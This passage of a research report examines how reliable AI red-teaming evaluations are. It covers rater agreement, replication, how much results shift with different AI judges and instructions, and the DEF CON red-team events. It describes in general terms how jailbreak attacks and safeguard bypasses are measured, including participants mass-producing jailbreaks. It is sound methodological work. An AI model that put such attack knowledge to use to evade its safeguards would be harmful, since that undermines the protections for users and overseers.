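Adjudicators can agree much more closely on some tasks. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments for their users. They listed 48 possible attacks on it, and one person scored the severity of each using a rubric. After two practice examples, eight other people from universities and industry independently scored 25 of the attacks using the same rubric.

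The raters never gave an overall verdict. For each threat, they filled in 11 standard measures of how easy a software flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does, which produce a score from 0 to 10 called CVSS. They also rated ten features of AI agents that could make the threat worse, such as autonomy and use of tools, as absent, partly present or fully present (0, 0.5 or 1). The researchers then calculated

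severity = 0.97 × (CVSS + sum of the ten ratings) / 2

and converted the result into a band. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High.

All eight people rated five of the threats, and four people rated each of the other 20, for a total of 120 ratings. In 111 of these ratings (92.5 per cent), the rater put the threat in the same band as the original scorer.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
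|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |

The AC2 figure is the least informative of the three. AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit when raters nearly agree. Here, two raters who choose neighbouring bands get around 90 per cent of the credit they would get for choosing the same one. Like AC1, AC2 also stays high when most ratings fall in one band. Aviv and colleagues had set 0.61 as the minimum for the lower end of AC2's interval, but they acknowledge that this threshold comes from a scale for kappa and that nobody has validated it for AC2. Alpha's interval extends well below 0.61.

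One band probably did dominate, with about three-quarters of the ratings, and it was almost certainly Medium. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any version of the system. The paper does not report how the 25 rated threats were split between bands, but the agreement figures allow a rough estimate. If nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring bands, the observed disagreement in the formula for alpha is about 0.077, which makes the chance disagreement, Dₑ, about 0.39. For two neighbouring bands with shares p and 1 − p, Dₑ equals 2p(1 − p), so the larger share, p, is about 0.74.

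The raters still did better than if they had answered "Medium" every time, matching the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. Always answering "Medium" would have matched in at most 88, because four of the five threats that everybody rated were originally scored High, and those four account for 32 ratings.

In a smaller check in the same paper, two cybersecurity specialists judged whether each of 16 of the threats was valid and distinct from the others. One called all 16 distinct and the other 15. Aviv and colleagues report 93.75 per cent agreement, slightly more than in the severity study, but kappa is exactly zero.

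The rubric in the severity study may have helped raters agree because it divides a difficult judgement into 21 small ones and combines them with a formula. The severity bands are also wide, so many differences between raters don't change a threat's band. For example, a threat with a severity of 5.5 would become High only if its ten ratings rose by 3 points in total. Near a boundary, however, a small difference can change the band. One threat in the study has a CVSS score of 8.3 and ratings that sum to 6.5, which gives a severity of 7.2. If one rating fell by half a point, the severity would be 6.9 and the threat would be Medium.

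This study does not show that a structured rubric would have raised agreement in Anthropic's exercise. Its eight raters assessed written descriptions of threats to a payment system, not an AI model's replies, and the questionnaire specified which version of the system to consider. The study also had no comparison group that graded the same threats holistically, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement was due to the rubric rather than the material or the raters' expertise.

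### Agreement with one's own earlier scores

When two adjudicators disagree, each may have a settled view, or one of them may have been careless. Giving both people the same material again helps to distinguish these cases. Researchers in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnosis routinely do this, but Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that data on self-agreement are completely missing for the human ratings in existing benchmarks of AI-written text. (The paper's own measurements are of AI judges, whose alpha across three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on one test of summaries.)

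Suppose that scores from different adjudicators correlate at 0.5, and that each adjudicator's scores correlate at 0.8 with their own scores a month later. In generalisability theory, half of the variance then comes from differences between responses that all the adjudicators recognise, 30 per cent from individual adjudicators' stable views about particular responses, and 20 per cent from noise. Clearer instructions might reduce the variance from individual views, while asking adjudicators to concentrate harder could reduce only the noise.

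*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how far the same eight people agreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. They rated how similar pairs of AI responses were from 1 to 5, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, each person saw three of their pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two responses swapped.

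| What people rated | Repeats with the same score | Repeats within one point | Ratings by different people within one point | Alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84% | 0.61 |

If people had differed from themselves as much as they differed from one another, about 13 of the 72 repeated scores would have moved by two points or more, but none did. When scoring meaning, people repeated their own scores most often but agreed least with others. They seem to have had fairly stable but different ideas about what makes two answers mean the same thing.

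The numbers are small, however, and the repeats came in the same session, so some people may have remembered their first answers. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) reports a test in which one person classified the same news articles by topic twice, with the earlier labels hidden the second time. Alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did the same task. News topics are easier to define than harm, so self-agreement on red-team conversations could well be lower.

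A person can be inconsistent in a systematic way. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes someone who several times divided the same ancient myths into passages and labelled each passage's function. In one myth, when a passage's label changed, the new label was that of an adjacent passage 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance. The labeller had used much the same sequence of labels each time, but shifted by one passage. An adjudicator who reads a long conversation twice might similarly notice the same failure both times but assign it to different turns, which would matter if the score depends on the turn.

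Agreement may also depend on the time between ratings. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), several people labelled the sentiment of tweets. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they all labelled within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower when more than a day separated the first label from the last. This is weak evidence that standards drift. The gaps were longest in the later batches, when academic pressure had led the annotators to spread out their work, so tiredness or haste could also explain the fall. A kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for tweets, and people who label the same tweet within a minute may be talking to each other.

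Adjudicators also learn as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after the main part of a project on recognising social influence techniques. If an adjudicator changes a score between rounds, the second score may be better. To measure repeatability, evaluators should finish training adjudicators first, wait long enough for them to forget individual items, and hide their old scores.

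### Running the whole evaluation again

A second team repeating a whole evaluation from its published description has to recruit people, write instructions and build an interface, and each of these steps could change the result. Researchers in natural language processing have tried this in a project called ReproHum.

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues report that only 13 per cent of the human evaluation papers they considered were both practical to repeat and accompanied by enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether a repeat would mean much. They had to standardise the experiments before repeating them.

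Since 2021, teams have repeated evaluations through a series of shared tasks. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the fifth. For the 2024 round, Loakman and Lin repeated part of a study of software that explains fact-checkers' verdicts (*ReproHum #0087-01*, 2024). For each of 40 claims, people ranked three explanations by how well they covered the important points. The results differed slightly from those of the original study but supported its main conclusions.

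The matching order is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test to pass. Three explanations can appear in only six orders, so two sets of random average ranks would match one time in six. One of the three was also a reference explanation rather than a model's output. Matching the original scores would be harder than matching their order, and a developer who claims that an attack success rate is below 5 per cent needs the scores to match.

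Other repeated evaluations matched the original results less closely. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes how an evaluation of software that finds errors in machine translations was repeated with the original researchers' help. The new results generally supported the original ones, but some differences between the two sets were statistically significant. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a repeated study of text simplification in which both human scores and one of the two automatic scores were worse the second time, while the other automatic score was better.

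Repeats can also fail for reasons other than human judgement. The same review lists a system for recognising names in text whose automatic score was 20 points lower on a second attempt than the published score, even though the original researcher gave feedback. In other cases, the scripts did not run. Evaluations that remain available long enough to be repeated also tend to be better documented, so successful repeats probably give too favourable a picture of the rest.

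The largest repeats of expert judgement come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the 2014 experiment on 166 papers and reports that the committees agreed on about half of the papers they accepted, compared with 23.5 per cent if they had chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which the committees reached different decisions on 23.0 per cent of 882 papers. With an acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent, random decisions would have differed on about 35 per cent. Kappa works out at about 0.35 in both years, and in 2021, as in 2014, each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted. Each decision drew on several expert reviewers, so combining opinions does not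 by itself make a verdict reproducible. The accept-or-reject cut-off may explain part of the disagreement, because a small change in score can reverse the decision on the many papers close to it.

Repeating a red-team exercise requires new attackers as well as new adjudicators. The nearest thing to evidence on this comes from Weidinger and colleagues, who sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of three exercises and used software to group them by topic. The exercises were their own, Anthropic's, and a public one at the hacker conference DEF CON.

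| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Account passwords and security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% |

The table shows that little can be predicted about the content of one red-team exercise from the content of another. It does not record a failed replication, because the exercises had different models, instructions and aims. Weidinger and colleagues generated their attackers' instructions from a template that specified the rule to break, the type of use, how aggressive to be and, where relevant, the group to target. They suggest that exercises with similar templates would be easier to compare, but they did not test this, which would require giving the same instructions to a second team of attackers.

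## How the result changes with the scoring criterion, the instructions and the judge

When a repeated red-team exercise gives a different success rate, the attackers, instructions and adjudicators have usually all changed, so nobody can tell which change caused the difference. A few recent experiments change one part of an evaluation and keep most of the rest fixed. Wan and colleagues scored the same responses in eight ways. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave the same AI attacker 45 sets of instructions. Other teams have replaced the AI judge or rerun the same judge on the same material.

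### Where papers get their definition of harm

Before their experiment, Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers that red-team text-based AI systems. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, but only 5 give their own definition of harm and 23 give none. Another 23 take a definition from earlier work, and 18 leave it to the AI model that does the scoring. Some papers fall into more than one of these groups. Only 13 papers used human adjudicators. The instructions for AI judges range from a rubric with many rules to a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5.

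Borrowing a definition would make results easier to compare if every team borrowed the same one. This is one purpose of public test sets such as HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with its own classifier. But the borrowed definitions in the 76 papers came from many different places, and often the only definition was whatever the borrowed classifier or instructions implied.

### Eight ways of scoring the same responses

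Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two small Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests. They scored all 2,080 responses with eight automated methods taken from the papers they had reviewed. The simplest method counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of 37 refusal phrases. Three others are safety classifiers, and the remaining four are different sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The paper's first author labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks without seeing the automated verdicts.

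The table covers those 1,040 responses. "Missed" is the number of the first author's 48 successes that a method did not count, and "added" is the number of successes it counted beyond those 48.

| Scoring method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed | Added | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adjudicator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
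| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The automated rates run from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. All eight methods rejected 918 of the responses and all eight accepted 10, so they were unanimous on 89 per cent. However, most of that agreement is about responses that nobody would call a success. The methods disagreed about 112 of the 122 responses that at least one of them counted as a success.

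Two judges can also reach the same total while disagreeing about which responses succeeded. GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 scale and the human adjudicator each counted 48 successes, but only 32 responses were counted by both.

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gives the opposite result. This is mainly because the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama 3, 14 of which were misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human adjudicator did not count as successes. Of these, 32 contained a refusal phrase, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation receives the response without the request, and a refusal that mentioned a bomb sometimes triggered it.

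This reversal was the exception, since the other six methods put the two models within a point of each other, as the human labels did. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was still statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The choice of method mattered much less when the true difference was large. All eight methods showed the second attack succeeding far more often than the first, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A reader can therefore have some confidence in a large difference whatever the scoring method, but not in a difference of two or three points between models that rarely fail.

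Changing the cutoff changes the success rate even when the scores stay the same. On the 1-to-5 scale, counting every score of 3 or more gives a success rate of 4.6 per cent. Counting only a 5, as some papers do, gives 1.3 per cent and lowers kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. The rate on the 0-to-10 scale varied much less, from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent across the cutoffs tested, because the scores clustered at the two ends. A published cutoff is therefore more useful if the paper also shows how the scores are distributed.

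### Complying with a request and causing harm

Flagging a refusal is a mistake, but other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Wan and colleagues distinguish instruction compliance, which is whether the model did what the request asked, from harmful consequence, which is whether the output could cause harm. One response to a request for fake news was a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, followed by a note that the story was false. The model had more or less complied, but few people would be fooled. Another response agreed to a request about making a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce, so it neither complied nor caused harm.

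The list of refusal phrases is at best a rough test of compliance. It would count the pizza headline as a success because the model did not refuse. It also contains "never" and "is not", which can easily appear in a compliant answer. The HarmBench classifier checks for a clear instance of the requested behaviour, while Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe text.

The better criterion depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A developer checking whether a model's refusal training has held up can reasonably measure compliance. Someone estimating the damage an attacker could do needs to go beyond compliance and find out whether the output would work, or whether anybody would believe it.

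Studies that use human labels also have to make this choice. Under Wan and colleagues' written rule, obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction don't count as successful attacks when the request is for something like fake news. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of AI judges, people scored responses from 1 to 5. A response that largely complies but is presented as fiction scores 4, which counts as harmful. The same satirical news story could therefore be a failed attack in one study and a successful one in the other, with a human-verified label in both.

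The kappas in the table show how closely each method matched one person applying one rule. The first author wrote that rule after labelling 520 pilot responses and then supplied all 1,040 labels, so the study doesn't measure how closely a second person would have agreed. Given the level of agreement between people in Anthropic's exercise and in STAR, another adjudicator could well have ranked the eight methods differently. The sets of instructions for GPT-4o also differ in several ways, so the study cannot show that written criteria caused the highest kappa. Wan and colleagues describe the human labels as a reference point rather than the truth, and the main finding doesn't depend on them, because the eight methods also disagree with one another.

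### Changing the instructions

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 190 automated red-teaming methods and 38 exercises with human attackers, and found 13 ways the instructions and surrounding conditions differed. Some organisers asked attackers to find any bad behaviour, while others named one area of risk and listed its subtypes. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and the time allowed from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organisers did not publish their instructions.

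To test whether the wording of the instructions matters, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five openly available models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable responses. A single AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored these on a ten-point scale, and scores of 6 or more counted as successes.

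| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a subtype of it | 16.1% |
| Name a subtype and one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Include examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Include a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| No definition of harm | 18.7% |

All four properties predicted success in the statistical model, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, so those comparisons are experimental. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell steadily for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7 per cent. That last increase accounts for the whole rise in the overall figures. The researchers also used only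 one specific harm of each kind, so the result could depend on which three they chose. A harm that models are well protected against would make specific instructions look ineffective.

The researchers recorded length, examples and definitions afterwards as features of the five original texts, rather than assigning them. The rates in the table imply that two of the five texts included examples and two included definitions. Each comparison therefore sets two organisations' instructions against three others', and those texts differ in many other ways. Thousands of attacks per text do not make up for having only five texts. The result for length is also fragile, because long instructions have the higher success rate in the table but short ones do better once the model adjusts for the other factors.

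Feffer and colleagues repeated the simulations with an unnamed proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same patterns. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to one attacker. But they started from the same five texts, so the repetition doesn't help separate the effect of examples from the effects of other features of the texts that contained them.

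The kind of harm that the organisers name in the instructions affects the success rate nearly as much as which of the five models they test. In the statistical model, a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies them by about 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17 per cent, those changes would give about 21 and 20 per cent. The kind of harm matters partly because it changes what the attackers ask for, so success rates for different harms do not estimate the same quantity.

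The attackers were all AI systems, so any effect on human testers is an inference. Language models are known to be sensitive to wording, and Feffer and colleagues say that finding some effect was "close to a foregone conclusion". People might respond quite differently. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger an AI system's tendency to refuse, whereas a human tester might use the same definition as a list of things to try. People can also ask the organisers to clarify the instructions, or read only part of them. Some evidence suggests that instructions steer people, such as the absence of requests for malicious code in Anthropic's exercise, but that exercise had no comparison group. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run experiments with human testers, not as a substitute.

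### Whether an AI judge gives the same verdict twice

An AI judge often gives different verdicts when it is run a second time, even with the same instructions. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three AI judges three times each on a task of choosing the better of two conversations or declaring a tie. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same answer all three times in only 61 per cent of cases.

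The obvious remedy is to turn off the random sampling that makes a model's output vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on a human-labelled task in which the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to its article. They compared one ordinary run, a majority vote of three runs, and a run without sampling. The figures are balanced accuracy, which weights faithful and unfaithful summaries equally.

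| AI judge | One run, on average | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the losses are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The gains from a majority vote are small but more convincing. Turning off sampling mainly makes the judge repeat its answers, including its mistakes. These tests measured general text quality, so the size of the problem may differ in safety tests.

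Replacing the judge can change the result much more than rerunning the same judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn tests, two newly released judges gave success rates that differed by about 30 per cent for two of the models. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports that its judges' verdicts on single responses were only moderately correlated, and warns against treating one judge's success rate as the truth.

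Different judges do sometimes give similar totals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as judges of 3,150 responses in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 417 responses (13 per cent) unsafe and Claude labelled 478 (15 per cent). In a sample of 300, people found 136 unsafe responses and GPT-4o found 150. These totals are close, but they don't show how often the verdicts on individual responses matched. Judges can disagree about individual responses and still reach the same total, as in Wan and colleagues' example of two totals of 48.

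### How accurate AI judges are on difficult responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the bleakest results. Its researchers used five attack methods and 100 HarmBench requests to collect responses from four openly available models. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that an AI judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. The hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz, and when the researchers checked 90 of their assignments, they agreed with the labellers on "harmful" or "harmless" 95 per cent of the time.

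People called only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but the counts fit its description of the scores.) The researchers then tested four other AI judges on 2,746 of the responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack. Average accuracy was about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

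Changing the cutoff did not help. One judge, JailJudge, scored a randomly chosen harmful response from Llama 3.1 higher than a randomly chosen harmless one with a probability of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Random scores would give 0.5.

The title exaggerates what the study shows about AI judges in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already scored as successful, which excluded most plain refusals. If a judge correctly scores 9,000 obvious refusals and gets 57 per cent of another 1,000 responses right, its overall accuracy is nearly 96 per cent. A developer could truthfully publish that figure even though the judge is close to useless on the responses that determine the success rate.

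Some of the errors may also come from differences in definition. The labellers scored compliance even if the instructions in a response would fail in practice, so a judge that scores real danger would be counted wrong when it disagreed with them. The four judges are also specialised, openly available models, some built on much older ones, so the results don't show how well the largest current models would do on the same responses.

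*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines the scoring methods in Garak, an openly available program that automatically tests AI models for weaknesses. Most of these methods are fixed rules, such as matching keywords. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models and rescored the responses with an AI judge, Grok 4.1. Grok's scores differed from Garak's on more than 5 per cent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them.

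In "Misleading", one of those six categories, the two methods disagreed on 97 per cent of responses. Verdicts given at random would disagree on about 50 per cent, so Erez and colleagues' description of the consistency in the six categories as near random is wrong for at least this one. The likely explanation is that the methods applied opposite ideas of success, or that one called nearly everything a success and the other nearly nothing.

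Erez and colleagues used a third AI system, GPT-5.2, as the standard for judging which method was better. Across the 22 categories, Garak's own methods matched GPT-5.2's verdicts on 72 per cent of responses and Grok matched them on 89 per cent. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with another AI judge, which might make the same mistakes as Grok. The only human check was by the first author, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them (a kappa of 0.85).

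That check is small, but it limits how misleading the comparison can be. If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7 per cent of responses and every error favoured Grok over Garak, Grok's true accuracy would be 82 per cent and Garak's would be 79. Grok would still be ahead, but by 3 points instead of 17. The real gap is probably between those two figures.

The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the evaluator. The margin for each category is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so the rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction.

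### Proposed corrections

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "success" verdicts that people confirm. The correction matters most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a success, 10,000 failed attempts at a request will produce about ten false successes, and one is enough to count the attack as successful on that request. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction.

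The correction removes false alarms but leaves out the successes that the judge missed:

true rate = reported rate × precision + (missed successes / all responses)

The study could not estimate the last term, because people did not label any of the responses that the first judge had rejected. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier counted 33 successes in 1,040 responses, of which 27 matched the human labels, and it missed another 21. Its reported rate is therefore 3.2 per cent, against a human rate of 4.6 per cent. Multiplying by precision lowers the estimate to 2.6 per cent, which is further from the human figure. The list of refusal phrases counts many false successes and misses few real ones, so the same correction improves its estimate, from 6.5 to 3.9 per cent. An evaluator cannot know whether the correction will help without also labelling some of the rejected responses.

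The study also proposes collecting several flagged responses for each request before declaring that an attack has worked. If each flag has a 22 per cent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71 per cent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so further flags on those requests would add little. For the same reason, a panel of AI judges did not solve the problem. Erez and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote of three AI judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88.1 per cent of responses, slightly less than Grok alone.

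*A Coin Flip for Safety* also selects the 41 requests on which the judges did best and releases them as a test set called ReliableBench. Average accuracy on these is 70 per cent. Part of that gain may be luck, since the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A larger concern is that the easiest harms to judge aren't necessarily the most important. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, so a test limited to easy cases could become more reliable by leaving out propaganda. The paper's other test set, JudgeStressTest, has 971 responses that at most one of the four judges scored correctly. It is probably more useful for improving judges than for comparing models.

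Erez and colleagues suggest replacing Garak's methods with an AI judge only where the judge does better. In their test, replacing 17 methods gave 89.9 per cent agreement with GPT-5.2, while replacing all 22 gave 89.3 per cent. The difference is tiny, but the approach is sensible because a fixed rule can be the better choice for a well-defined attack, and it gives the same verdict each time.

### Why a check against people inherits their disagreement

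Researchers who check an AI judge against people usually treat one label per response as correct, but when people disagree, an AI judge can match only some of them. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's comparison of conversations, alpha was 0.48 between people and 0.43 between people and the best AI judge. It would be unfair to call that judge unreliable for falling short of 0.8, since the people did too, but coming close to the human figure doesn't make it valid.

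Combining several people's labels into one does not necessarily help. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider cases where more than one answer is reasonable and separate the rater's decision into two steps. The rater first works out which answers are defensible, then picks among them if the form allows only one. People and AI judges may find the same answers defensible but have different habits when forced to choose. An ordinary agreement score does not separate those habits from the judgement itself.

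A made-up example shows how this can lead evaluators to select the wrong judge. Suppose that 100 responses include 20 that are clearly harmful, 40 that are clearly harmless and 40 that could reasonably be given either label. When forced to choose, people cautiously call all 40 borderline responses harmful. Judge A gets every clear case right but calls the borderline ones harmless. Judge B calls the borderline ones harmful, as people do, but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B agrees with people on 90 responses and Judge A on only 60, so evaluators using a standard agreement check would select Judge B, although Judge A never gave an unreasonable answer.

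Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial AI models rate the toxicity of text from a public collection of online comments. The judge that scored best on the usual measures of agreement performed up to 34 per cent worse than the judge selected by methods that allow for several reasonable answers. The study tested toxicity ratings rather than red-team conversations, but they point out that the same bias would distort an attack success rate if the judge resolved borderline cases differently from people.

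Their remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. In the example above, the success rate is 60 per cent when the human raters are forced to choose and 20 per cent when Judge A is. With a "maybe" option, the evaluators could report that 20 per cent of responses were clearly harmful and another 40 per cent were borderline, and readers could decide how to count the borderline ones.

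## Large public and government red-team exercises

In August 2023, 2,244 visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make AI models misbehave, in what the organisers called the largest public red-team event. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each person had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants could try 21 challenges, and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

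*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, reports 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. It gives the acceptance rate as 45.39 per cent, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3 per cent. The higher figure would fit a total of about 5,950 submissions, so perhaps some were never graded. The acceptance rate is the share of participants' claimed successes that graders upheld. It is not an attack success rate in the usual sense, because participants submitted only the conversations they believed were successes. Accepted submissions make up 15.5 per cent of all conversations.

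Some challenges were much easier to grade than others. In the most popular one, participants had to extract a hidden credit card number, so a grader only needed to compare two numbers. Five challenges about false information required an error that Wikipedia could confirm. Another asked for "a harmful response", obtained without the techniques on a handout, but did not define harm. The overall acceptance rate combines all of these challenges, so those that participants attempted most often count the most. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while a challenge to show that a model treats a minority group differently because of overcorrection drew 191.

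The slides define an accepted submission as one "deemed as successful", but they don't give the rule for success, who applied it, or any figure for agreement between graders. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence later published a report of the findings. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, people from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, helped write the report. The writers say they did the analysis independently and sent the report to their civil society, government and corporate partners for review before publishing it.

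### A criterion that changed during the event

The second DEF CON exercise, in 2024, had a different design, so it cannot serve as a repeat of the first. Its 495 participants looked for flaws in a single system, the openly available model OLMo and its safety filter, and submitted 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A panel from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo, and the UL Research Institutes, which worked with it on safety, judged the reports and paid cash for good ones.

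A report had to show that the system broke a claim in its documentation, called a model card. The organisers had made those claims "lofty and unachievable" to give people something to attack. An accepted report therefore showed a gap between the model and its model card, and a more modest card would have led to fewer accepted reports for the same model.

Participants received a rubric that asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it violated the documentation. *Rubric*, by AI Village, which hosted the event, describes this as a crude scoring scheme, meant for quick grading because the organisers worried about being swamped. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that the participant had shown a single bad reply of a known kind, while the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure.

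That distinction was new to many hackers, and the panel changed its criteria twice on the first day. It first began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the safeguards, at $50 each. At the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The same report of a single jailbreak could therefore have been rejected on Friday morning, earned $50 that afternoon and been rejected again on Saturday.

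McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted or how often its members agreed. The panel paid out $7,400, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. If the other payments were all awards of $50 or $500, and at least two were $500, the panel rewarded between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports (10 to 55 per cent).

The paper gives more information about why the judgements were hard. Whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and some content is illegal in one country and acceptable in another. The panel had to look up whether certain chemical formulas were dangerous and consult legal experts. While judging, it also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, OLMo received an instruction to refuse but could still answer. Some of the accepted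 flaws may therefore have come from that set-up rather than from the model or filter.

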